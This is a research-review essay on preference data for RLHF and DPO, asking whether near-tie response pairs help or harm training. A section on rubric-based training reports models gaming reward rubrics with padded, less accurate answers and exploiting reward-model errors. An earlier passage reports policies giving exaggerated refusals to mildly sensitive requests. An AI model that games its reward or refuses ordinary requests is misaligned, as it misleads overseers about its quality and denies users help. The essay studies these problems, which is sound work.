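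What people accept also changes. Chen and colleagues found that, for 14 pairs of models that had not been updated, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. The share of votes for a winner fell correspondingly, while ties stayed level. Among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Voters could reject a response for a flaw they had tolerated a year earlier, but their view of which response was better held steady. This favors comparisons over absolute ratings for any dataset that takes months to collect, though it doesn't favor close comparisons in particular.

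A better argument is that in some cases a small difference has large consequences. A fluent answer may contain a single false claim, and with a borderline request, a slight change in wording separates a helpful caution from a useless refusal. The early Anthropic project led by Bai encountered both problems.

### What Anthropic saw in 2022

Bai and colleagues found that their reward model was less accurate on high-scoring pairs, and they attributed this partly to a shortage of good responses in its training data. Of their three explanations, this is the only one that more data of the right kind would directly address.

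The same decline appeared as the models improved. Their final reward model was right on 74% of test comparisons between responses from the initial model, 70% when the responses came from best-of-*n* selection (usually the best of 16), and 67% when they came from policies trained with reinforcement learning. The labels may also have become noisier, so the drop can't be attributed to the reward model alone.

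Another experiment shows more directly that reward models are less dependable at high scores. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one of them to train a policy. Both reward models gave the policy's responses similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other. Some of the policy's apparent progress had come from errors in that reward model.

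Their remedy was to collect fresh comparisons between the latest policies' responses roughly once a week and retrain the reward model on old and new data together. To check whether this helped, they trained two policies from datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came entirely from the initial model, and the other drew equally on the initial model, best-of-*n* selection and the newer policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

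This is good evidence for collecting comparisons between good responses, but not for collecting near-ties. The mixture changed the quality of the responses, the models that wrote them and probably their variety, all at the same time. And because the project discarded the weakest preferences, the reward model was never trained on the closest comparisons. The remedy also has limits. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining on updated human feedback slows the exploitation of reward-model errors, but the gains shrink with each round.

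The fluent false answer appeared in a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, on which the reward model scored 86%. The model made three confident mistakes, each time preferring a polished but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the model strongly preferred a wrong explanation of the Electoral College to a response admitting ignorance and suggesting Google. The explanation ran to several paragraphs but gave the total number of electors as 270 and the number needed to win as 250, when the real figures are 538 and 270.

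People often cite this sort of failure as a reason to train on subtle pairs, although the two responses here are a brief apology and a civics lesson. Only the errors are subtle, since a reader has to know the subject to catch them. In the terms used earlier, the pair is hard for the model, but its responses are far apart in wording. Bai and colleagues also note that researchers wrote both responses by hand, whereas the reward model had trained only on text from language models, so the example may have been unfamiliar as well as hard. A pair that taught the missing skill would contrast the correct explanation with the same explanation containing the wrong numbers. RM-Bench checks for the same weakness. *RightDiff* (2026) describes it as a test of sensitivity to small differences in content and resistance to polished style.

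The trouble with borderline requests came from how the project collected its data on harmful ones. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and then picked the *more* harmful of two responses, which let them explore its failures. These comparisons showed what to avoid but gave almost no guidance on what made a reply excellent. A flat refusal was enough for a high score. At one stage, many policies reacted to anything remotely sensitive with the same exaggerated reply, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure.

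Bai and colleagues wanted a model that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it. Such a reply and a flat refusal are about equally harmless, so a comparison on harm alone can't separate them. The researchers eased the problem by using more prompts about helpfulness, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response in future. This is a clearer case for subtle pairs than the election example because both responses are acceptable on the main criterion, the difference between them matters to the user, and the training data left that difference out.

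### Errors at the top of the scale

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied divided raters, turned the concern about high-scoring responses into a theorem in *Chasing the Tail*. The theorem explains why errors about the best responses can do more damage than errors about the rest.

Zhang's team start from the formula for the best possible policy, in which training multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. The reward $r$ is now a proxy, such as a reward model's score, which may differ from the response's true reward. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further training pushes the policy towards high proxy scores. They assume that training reaches this optimum exactly, and add two conditions.

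First, the true rewards of the starting policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A response's true reward is therefore its rank among them, so a response with a reward of 0.9 is better than 90% of what the starting policy would write. The average true reward after training is also the win rate against the starting policy.

Second, a function $f$ turns each true reward into a proxy score, and the proxy scores, like the true rewards, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proxy can put responses in the wrong order, but it can't compress them all into a narrow range.

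Under these conditions, the policy drifts equally far from its starting point whatever the reshuffling. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard way to compare two probability distributions. What the reshuffling does change is the quality of the result:

$$\text{average true reward} = \int_0^1 t\, w(t)\, dt, \qquad w(t) = \frac{e^{f(t)/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

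Here $t$ is a response's true reward and $f(t)$ is its proxy score. The formula is a weighted average of true rewards, and the weight $w(t)$ rises steeply with the proxy score. With $\beta$ at 0.02, a response with a proxy score of 1.0 gets about 148 times the weight of one at 0.9. After training, more than 99% of the policy's responses come from the top tenth by proxy score.

Suppose a proxy ranks everything correctly except that it reverses the order of the best tenth. It gives the very best response a score of 0.9, and gives a score of 1.0 to one that really belongs at 0.9. Training then concentrates on responses with true rewards just above 0.9, and the average comes out at 0.92 instead of 0.98. Putting other errors into the formula gives these results:

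| Error in the proxy | Average true reward, $\beta$ = 0.02 | Average true reward, $\beta$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Bottom tenth reversed | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Bottom nine tenths reversed | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Top tenth reversed | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Top half reversed | 0.52 | 0.63 |

With a correct proxy, training at $\beta$ = 0.02 is about as selective as picking the best of 50 samples, and training at $\beta$ = 0.2 is about as selective as picking the best of four. Under strong selection, a proxy that is right about only the top tenth of responses does better than one that is wrong about only the top tenth. Under weak selection, the second proxy does much better. A developer who uses weak selection should therefore worry more about a reward model that can't recognize bad responses than about one that misjudges only the best.

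Evidence from mathematics is consistent with this account of strong selection. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) had leading reward models choose among 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. The gap between the reward model's choice and a perfect choice often widened as the number of samples grew, and in some settings accuracy fell. This suggested that correct answers scored higher on average, but wrong ones could still dominate the highest scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an example of a long, step-by-step solution that was wrong and ignored the required format, yet scored higher than 99.8% of all the responses.

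But a right answer and a wrong answer to a mathematics problem are far apart in quality. These errors, like those in the theorem, are about high-scoring responses rather than close ones. If the proxy instead reverses the order inside each of a hundred equal bands of the scale, it misjudges every pair of responses from the same band, and all of those pairs have gaps below 0.01. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the average true reward then falls by less than 0.001, compared with 0.06 when the proxy reverses the top tenth.

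The theorem supports subtle pairs more strongly if training happens in rounds. After a successful round, the new policy mostly writes responses from the old top tenth. Those responses fill the whole scale from 0 to 1 when measured against the new policy, so a reward model that can't order them can't rank most of what the policy now writes. Small differences matter more once the large ones are gone, which is the strongest theoretical reason for collecting closer pairs as a model improves. It also matches what the Anthropic project did each week.

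It has a limit, though, because ranks don't show how much better one response is than another. Once every likely response is so good that users can't tell them apart, the formula still records a loss when the proxy reverses their order, but users lose nothing. Training on such pairs can even do harm. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a method that took the highest- and lowest-scoring of a model's responses to each prompt and trained the reward model to widen the gap. For one question, the two were "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which mean the same thing, so the reward model could only learn to prefer one phrasing.

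The condition that the proxy score depends only on the true reward is also stricter than it looks, because it requires two equally good responses to always get the same score. Reward models often break this condition, for example by overrating long answers. The theorem shows where a mistake would do harm, but not how reward models come to make mistakes or whether training on close pairs would correct them.

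### Teaching a rubric to separate good answers

Excellent responses are rare in the starting policy's output, so a developer who wants them has to get them from a stronger model. An ordinary reward model may then learn to reward patterns typical of the stronger model instead of what makes its answers good. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this with a rubric, a checklist of yes-or-no criteria written for one prompt. Each criterion has a weight. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight.

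GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric from each prompt alone, then read two responses to the prompt and revised the rubric to distinguish them. In one condition both responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which the researchers call a good model, and in another both came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they call a great one. The most elaborate condition used candidates from 16 leading models. Each round scored them with the current rubric, then revised the rubric to separate the top two.

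For one medical prompt, revising the rubric separated two responses that had tied. The prompt describes a girl with chills, double vision, a swollen optic disc and a history of pain at the inner corner of the eye. Both responses correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot in a vein behind the eyes, called it an emergency and recommended antibiotics, and both scored 18 out of 20 on the initial rubric. Only one recommended an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis, so GPT-4.1 added a criterion for it. After this and the other changes, the scores were 25 and 22 out of 27.

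The researchers used each set of rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' responses with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same model. The table gives the win rates. Its last column gives the score on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians. Supervised fine-tuning on Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses serves as a comparison.

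| Training | General prompts | Health prompts | Finance prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% | 0.300 |
| Initial rubrics | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 |
| Revised with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 |
| Revised with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 |
| Revised with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.335 |
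| Revised with four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 |

Great pairs beat good pairs in every column. Using one great pair instead of one good pair raises the win rate on general prompts by only 3.3 percentage points, and with 1,000 test prompts each win rate has a margin of error of about 3 points. On a second set of general prompts, from Chatbot Arena, the gain was only 0.3 points. The consistent order across subjects is more convincing than any single difference. In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained with the initial rubrics or a single revision peaked early and then got worse, while those trained with the most refined rubrics held up much longer.

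The researchers also checked how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two responses was better. Ties counted as errors, so some of the figures are below 50%. For pairs from the finished Qwen3-8B, which were mostly high in quality, agreement rose from 40.3% with the initial rubrics to 45.8% after one great pair and 49.2% after four. A good pair raised it only to 42.2%. For pairs from the weaker base model, agreement started at 66.2% and never passed 70%. The gains were therefore mainly among the high-quality pairs, as the theorem implies. However, rubrics from four diverse pairs trained better policies than rubrics from four pairs by one model, even though they agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly less often on the better responses (47.9%).

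The experiment compares levels of quality, not sizes of gap. Two answers from Flash-Lite may be as close to each other as two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If so, the good and great pairs were equally subtle, and the advantage of the great pairs came from their quality alone. Testing whether closeness helps would require comparing two sets of excellent pairs, one with small gaps and one with large gaps, which the experiment didn't do.

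These were also not preference pairs in the usual sense, since GPT-4.1 received no label saying which response was better. When the team trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on labeled pairs from the health prompts, pairs of great responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a lower win rate (22.4%) than pairs sampled from the policy itself (26.8%). Using both raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score unchanged, which the researchers took as a sign that the reward model had learned to favor whatever scores well with the judge. They had only about 5,000 pairs of each kind, and they note that other teams have trained successfully on other models' responses with far more data. The result still goes against the position, and it is the closest the study comes to a direct test.

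In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, revised them and judged the trained policies. Zhang and colleagues used one model for all three tasks so that differences between two models' preferences couldn't obscure the effect of the pairs. But a higher win rate may then show only that the policy got better at producing responses that GPT-4.1 prefers. The HealthBench results partly address this concern, because physicians decided what that benchmark's rubrics should contain.

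### How policies game rubrics

A rubric is a proxy too, and a policy can raise its score without writing better answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies how this happens. The team, several of whom had also worked on *Chasing the Tail*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts and had a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, check the results.

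Some of the gaming relied on mistakes by the model that checked the criteria during training. When GPT-4o-mini was the checker, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger checker, GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical mistakes were crediting a two-part criterion when the response met only one part, or crediting a claim that the response only implied.

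A better checker couldn't fix the rubrics themselves. The panel of three judges compared the original model with the one produced by medical training with the stronger checker. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

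The likely reason is that the rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to things a response should contain and under 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or long-winded. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for this explanation is a correlation, but the explanation fits their observation that the trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

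These results weaken the evidence from *Chasing the Tail* without overturning it. GPT-4.1 judged the final policies without seeing the rubrics and was told to ignore length, so its verdicts are closer to the judgments the panel made without rubrics than to those it made with them. But it was a single judge with a stake in the outcome. HealthBench is less independent than it appears, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that 76% of its weight also rewards the presence of something. A policy could therefore improve on it just by learning to add more content.

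Adding points together also lets a response miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward from easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. The revised medical rubric has this flaw. An urgent scan is worth two points, the same as telling the reader to seek immediate care. The response that omitted the scan could have tied its rival at 25 points by adding that advice and one remark about other nerves. GPT-4.1 had found the difference that mattered, but a policy could still make up for the missing scan with points from other criteria.

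Researchers have begun to test remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the rubric varies during training. This makes the rubric harder to exploit but can't supply missing criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair the rubric before reinforcement learning starts.

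## The case for leaving subtle pairs out

The Llama 2 team's reward models did barely better than chance on the closest pairs, but the team wrote that accuracy on more distinct responses matters most for improving the chat model. Others who would leave close pairs out add that the labels are often unreliable, and that a small model may fail to learn even from correct labels.

The Llama 2 team offered little direct evidence that a reward model's accuracy on distinct pairs leads to a better chat model. Raters agreed more on these pairs and reward models were more accurate on them, but to show an effect on the chat model, the team would have had to train policies with reward models that were accurate on different kinds of pairs. Zhang's theorem about proxy rewards gives the claim some support, since a proxy that reversed the order only among responses of nearly equal quality made the policy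 barely worse.

The team acted on the claim by changing the reward model's loss to require a larger score difference when raters had found the responses more distinct. With the stronger version of this change, accuracy on "significantly better" pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.7%, while accuracy on the closest pairs fell from 54.5% to 54.3%, a difference too small to mean much. The closest pairs apparently stayed in the training data, with no extra score difference required.

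Meta went further with its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that raters again chose among four strengths of preference, and that Meta kept only the pairs in the top two, "significantly better" and "better". It used this rule for both the reward model and DPO, on a model with 405 billion parameters. The paper doesn't compare the rule with training on all the pairs. The rule also discards more of the labeled pairs as models improve, because more of them are near-ties, although Meta offset this by making the prompts harder. The reward model may still have learned from some small differences, because raters sometimes edited the chosen response to improve it, and the model was trained to rank the edited version above the original.

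### Measuring what a model finds hard

Gao and colleagues used the model, rather than raters as Meta did, to identify pairs that were too close. They argue that even a correctly labeled pair can do harm if the model lacks the capacity to learn from it.

Their first measure of difficulty is the learned step. Write $\Delta_t$ for the amount by which the chosen response's implicit reward exceeds the rejected one's after $t$ steps of DPO training. Then

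$$\text{learned step} = \min\{\,t_0 : \Delta_t > 0.4 \ \text{ for all } t > t_0\,\}$$

A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the chosen response about a 60% chance of being preferred. If a model passes this threshold at step 50, drops below it at step 300 and passes it for good at step 500, the learned step is 500. The researchers computed the learned step only for pairs outside the training data, so it reflects what the model learned from other pairs rather than when the model saw the pair being measured.

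Finding the learned step takes a lot of compute because the model must be tested after every update, so the researchers mostly used validation loss, the loss on held-out pairs. A loss above 0.69 means the model ranks the two responses in the wrong order.

Among the 300 UltraFeedback pairs that the researchers tracked, the learned step ranged from 1 to more than 900. Mostly the same pairs were learned late in all 40 runs, so difficulty depends heavily on the pair. But every model would also learn a mislabeled pair late, because its label contradicts the pattern in similar pairs. Late learning therefore doesn't show that a pair is too complex.

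The size of a pair's quality gap is a poor guide to whether the pair is hard in this sense. The researchers sorted pairs into easy, medium and difficult by validation loss and compared the gaps in GPT-4's ratings and in a reward model's scores. The difficult pairs tended to have longer responses, and the reward model's scores tended to conflict more strongly with their labels, but the three groups overlapped so much that none of these features predicted difficulty well. A filter on validation loss would remove many pairs with large rating gaps and keep many with small ones.

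Later work has stretched the finding to other kinds of closeness. *Learning More from Less* (2026), which trains models to read charts, cites it as a reason to drop pairs built from two charts that look too alike, as scored by GPT-5-mini. It reports better performance from the smaller dataset, so the filter may well be good, but visual similarity is a different measure from validation loss. *DharmaOCR* (2026), on extracting text from documents, is more careful and treats pairs that are too difficult and pairs with very small score gaps as separate problems.

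### Training without the hardest pairs

To test whether hard pairs do harm, Gao and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on the smaller Argilla dataset. They used all the pairs in random order, all the pairs from easiest to hardest, or only the easiest pairs (50% of UltraFeedback and 60% of Argilla) in random order. A reward model called ArmoRM then compared the trained models' answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

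All four models did better without the hardest pairs, on both datasets. On UltraFeedback, including them lowered the win rate by 9.4%. The order mattered much less, since the easy pairs worked about as well shuffled as sorted. The researchers tuned the learning rate for random order and reused it for the other two conditions, so the choice of learning rate didn't put ordinary DPO at a disadvantage.

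They tested three other explanations for the damage, all on Mistral-7B and the Argilla data. The first was mislabeling, but reversing the labels on the hardest 40% didn't help. The second was that the hard pairs came from a different distribution, so a model moving on to them forgot what it had learned from the easy ones. The researchers mixed randomly chosen pairs into every batch to prevent this, but performance still fell. The third was an unsuitable learning rate, but raising or lowering it neither prevented nor delayed the fall.

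Two further results on UltraFeedback suggest that label errors aren't the main cause. Using ArmoRM to correct labels that conflicted with its scores raised the win rate by less than one percentage point. A version of DPO that assumes each label has a 60% chance of being right also made little difference. Both results are limited by the methods used, since ArmoRM, for example, can't correct errors it doesn't detect.

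The evidence against label errors as the cause of the damage is weaker than it looks. The researchers reversed labels only in the Argilla data, which they describe as high-quality. Errors were less likely to matter there than in UltraFeedback, where the damage was greater and which they say contains mislabeled pairs.

Their examples also point to errors. In the three easiest Argilla pairs, the chosen response is plain and the rejected one is written like an excited toddler's babble, with giggles and bounces. Near the point where performance starts to fall, the labels are right but the tasks take skill. One asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and another asks for a translation from Japanese into Filipino. Pairs like these may well exceed a small model's capacity.

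In one of the three hardest pairs, the prompt asks for punctuation in a short phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected response supplies it, and the chosen one does too but then adds a long travelogue. In another, the rejected response answers a multiple-choice question with one word, while the chosen one gushes about the World Cup in much the same childish voice that the model learned to avoid from the easy pairs. The researchers call the hardest pairs "likely mislabeled", and a larger model wouldn't make such labels more useful. Nine examples are too few to show how common each kind is, but they suggest that validation loss identifies both bad labels and hard tasks.

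### Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues turned the finding into a method called Selective DPO. It splits the dataset at random into two halves and trains a separate copy of the model on each half with DPO. It does this three times with different splits, which produces six models. Each pair gets a validation loss from each of the three models that didn't train on it. The method averages the three losses, ranks the pairs, keeps the easiest share and trains a fresh copy of the model on them once, from easiest to hardest.

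Training six models on half the data each takes as much compute as three ordinary DPO runs, and the final run comes on top of that. This is manageable for a small model. The researchers put the total for a 7-billion-parameter model at about eight hours on a single H100, a high-end AI processor. The developer also has to choose what share of the data to keep, and the researchers chose 50% for UltraFeedback.

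Selective DPO beat plain DPO by a wide margin in the original tests. Pang and colleagues later reran it while testing MixDPO, their own method for keeping small-gap pairs, and got much less consistent results. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a fixed set of 805 prompts. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Test | Length-controlled: DPO | Length-controlled: Selective DPO | Raw: DPO | Raw: Selective DPO |
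|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 15.1% | 27.1% | 12.5% | 28.9% |
| Gao and colleagues: Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 18.2% | 24.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Pang and colleagues: Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 5.1% | 3.9% | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Pang and colleagues: Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 9.4% | 8.9% | 16.8% | 30.4% |
| Pang and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 2.4% | 3.1% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
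| Pang and colleagues: Llama-3-8B, Argilla | 2.9% | 3.6% | 12.2% | 5.2% |
| Pang and colleagues: Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 19.5% | 3.3% | 20.3% | 1.1% |

The two teams used different judges, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. In the rerun, Selective DPO's length-controlled win rate was lower than plain DPO's in three of five tests, though gaps of about one point could be chance with 805 prompts. The 1.1% win rate in the last row looks more like a failed run than a fair measure of the method. Pang's team had a rival method to promote, but they used the difficulty scores that Gao's team had released and say they tried to tune the competing methods well.

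The original results also have weaknesses. The researchers chose the 50% share using AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, though with a different judge, so the benchmark wasn't a fresh test. On Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark, Selective DPO still beat plain DPO, by 17.0% to 10.4% with Mistral-7B and by 24.1% to 15.9% with Llama-3-8B. The researchers took most of the figures for competing methods from an earlier paper instead of rerunning them. They also acknowledge that the method favors longer responses. This fits the rerun on Llama-3-8B, where the raw win rate nearly doubled while the length-controlled rate fell.

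Dropping hard pairs also seems to have made the models worse at mathematics. Mistral-7B scored 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before preference training. It scored 30.4% after plain DPO and only 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised its score to 28.6%. The researchers suggest that the filter had removed many mathematical pairs, and that the model often got the right answer but didn't put it in the required format. The other three models also scored lower with Selective DPO than with plain DPO, by between 0.8 and 6.1 points. These results weaken the case for dropping hard pairs, because a filter that favors what the model already finds easy may remove the pairs that teach it something new.

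### How far apart the two responses should be

Validation loss is a poor guide to quality gaps, but an experiment by Pang and colleagues provides separate evidence against small-gap pairs. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. The larger the gap, the better the trained model did on AlpacaEval 2. This shows that small-gap pairs are less useful than the same number of large-gap pairs, but not that adding them to the others does harm.

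*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes a much finer comparison. A common method samples five responses to each prompt from the model in training, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate fell from 45.2% with five samples to 42.0% with 400, although the researchers had expected more samples to help.

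To find out why, they drew 200 responses per prompt and scored them with ArmoRM. For each prompt, they calculated the mean score, $\mu$, and the standard deviation, $\sigma$, then picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those nearest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings and trained four models on each dataset, 84 in total.

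The best pairing was usually $\mu+2\sigma$ against $\mu-2\sigma$. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct it gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, compared with 34.6% for $\mu+2\sigma$ against $\mu+\sigma$. A check with 400 samples per prompt gave the same general picture:

| Rejected response | Win rate when the chosen response is the highest-scoring | Win rate when the chosen response is at $\mu+2\sigma$ |
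|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| $\mu$ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.4% | – |

The closest pairs did worst, but the results don't favor the widest gap either. Choosing a rejected response anywhere from $\mu-2\sigma$ to $\mu$ made little difference, so a developer could halve the gap and lose only a few points. The sharp losses came when both responses were well above average, and these are the pairs considered valuable in the argument from real use.

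Even the worst pairing slightly improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a win rate of about 24% before this training. Xiao and colleagues report that none of the 21 pairings left any of the four models worse than it started. These results support preferring wider gaps when samples are plentiful, but they contradict the stronger claim that close pairs damage a model.

The experiment also can't separate a weak signal from wrong labels. The preference labels came from ArmoRM's scores, and they are least reliable when two scores are close. The training loss barely fell when the highest-scoring response was paired with the one at $\mu+2\sigma$. The researchers suspect that the model couldn't distinguish the two responses, but nearly random labels would also produce a flat loss.

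Their explanation for the poor results at the other extreme is less convincing. They argue that the gap between the highest and lowest scores widens with more samples until the loss saturates and the model overfits. But DPO's loss uses only which response won, not ArmoRM's scores, so a wider score gap can affect training only through the responses themselves. The worst of 400 responses may be so bad that the model learns nothing useful from avoiding it.

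For practical use, the researchers recommend taking the lowest-scoring of five responses as the rejected one and the highest-scoring of a much larger number as the chosen one. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$. If the scores are normally distributed, it will lie only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean on average, but judging by the table, the difference hardly matters. With this rule, more samples generally helped, up to 200 for three of the models and up to 100 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

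Image generators show a similar pattern. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, generated four images per prompt and scored them with a reward model. Training on only the pair with the largest score gap worked better than training on all six pairs equally, and training on only the pair with the smallest gap worked worst. Using all four images and weighting each by its distance from the average score worked better than any of these.

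Some filtering methods don't aim to widen the gap between chosen and rejected responses. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) measures how much more probable the chosen response is than the rejected one under the starting model, and drops the pairs at both extremes, keeping about 95% of the data. Other teams report gains from favoring pairs with small gaps, which is the opposite of leaving subtle pairs out.

### Whether larger models need the filter

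If hard pairs do harm because they exceed a model's capacity, larger models should be able to use more of them. Gao and colleagues' comparison of model sizes tests this prediction. They trained Qwen-2.5 models on the Argilla data, sorted from easy to difficult, with ten runs for each size. They measured the win rate during training, fitted a parabola to the results and took its peak as the best share of data. The best share was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion.

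This trend is suggestive, but it rests on three points, each taken from a fitted parabola. A parabola has one peak and falls off equally on both sides, even if the real results don't. The win rates also came from ArmoRM, not from people.

Performance could peak partway through training because of the amount of training rather than the difficulty of the pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that more DPO training improved performance up to a point that depended on the task, and then harmed it. In a run sorted by difficulty, the hard pairs come last, when the model may already have had enough training. The learning-rate check partly addresses this, but it covered only Mistral-7B. A better test would continue training each model past its peak on fresh easy pairs and see whether performance still fell.

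The learning rate could also affect the comparison between sizes. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) found that the best settings didn't carry over reliably even between neighboring model sizes, and that larger Qwen3 models generally did better with lower learning rates. At 4 billion parameters, the best settings beat the worst by about 295 Elo points, which means the better model would win about 85% of comparisons. Unless the researchers tune each size separately, a difference between sizes in the best share of data may partly reflect how well the settings suited each model.

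A further experiment modestly supports the idea that difficulty depends on the model. Gao's team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs sorted by a 3-billion-parameter model's validation loss. This helped, but slightly less than sorting by the larger model's own loss. Most of the pairs that were hard for the small model were apparently hard for the larger one too, as one would expect if many of them had bad labels.

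If the size trend is real and the best share keeps rising at the same average rate with each doubling in size, it would reach 100% at about 70 billion parameters. That figure is a rough extrapolation and deserves little weight. Still, a developer who accepts the capacity argument should expect to drop fewer hard pairs when training a larger model, and eventually none. Even the largest of the three models is small by 2026 standards.

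No one appears to have repeated the experiment on models above 14 billion parameters, and the evidence from current practice is only indirect. The Olmo 3 team used DPO on a 32-billion-parameter model with 200,000 pairs, but varied the amount of data rather than its difficulty. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training on one of Olmo 3's datasets of deliberately unequal pairs, each pairing a large model's response with a tiny model's. Its reasoning is that the gap between the responses matters more than the quality of either.

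That idea comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which trained many versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs with different average quality gaps. Wider gaps improved results on 11 benchmarks until the gains leveled off at a gap of about 0.55 on the paper's scale. Like the other comparisons of gaps, this one shows that wide gaps work well, but not that adding close pairs would hurt a large model.

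Meta discarded close pairs when training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, which is far larger than any model in these experiments. This doesn't contradict the capacity argument, because Meta selected pairs by how strongly raters preferred one response, not by how difficult the pairs were for the model. But it suggests that the case for leaving pairs out of a large model's training has to rest on unreliable labels, because extra parameters can't make a rater's near-guess more reliable, even if they may help the model learn a difficult sum or translation.

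## The case for keeping subtle pairs but changing the training rule

Meta had enough data to discard its close pairs, but such pairs may make up a large share of the data for a developer with a smaller budget. Some researchers would keep them because they think the harm comes from the loss rather than the pairs. DPO's loss trains the policy to keep raising the chosen response's likelihood relative to the rejected one's, however similar the two are. A different loss might let the policy learn from the same pair without the side effects. The most closely studied side effect is likelihood displacement.

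### How both probabilities can fall

DPO's loss depends only on how much more probable the chosen response is than the rejected one. Suppose a policy gives the chosen response a probability of 40%, the rejected one 30%, and all other responses together 30%. After training, the figures are 20%, 3% and 77%. The chosen response has gone from 1.3 to 6.7 times as probable as the rejected one, so the loss has fallen. But the policy now produces the chosen response half as often, and most of its answers are now ones that no rater compared.

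Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call displacement benign if the responses that gain are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. (Razin also led the later study of how the spread of reward scores affects reinforcement learning.) Write $g_c$ for the change in the model's parameters that would raise the chosen response's log-probability fastest, and $g_r$ for the same thing for the rejected response. A small DPO step on one pair moves the parameters along $g_c - g_r$, so the chosen response's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

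$$\langle g_c,\; g_c - g_r\rangle = \|g_c\|^2 - \langle g_c, g_r\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. The term $\|g_c\|^2$ is how much the chosen response rises from being pushed up. The term $\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$ is how much it falls when the rejected response is pushed down, since that also lowers whatever the two have in common. This second term is near zero for unrelated responses, so the chosen response rises, but for similar responses it can exceed the first term, and then both responses fall.

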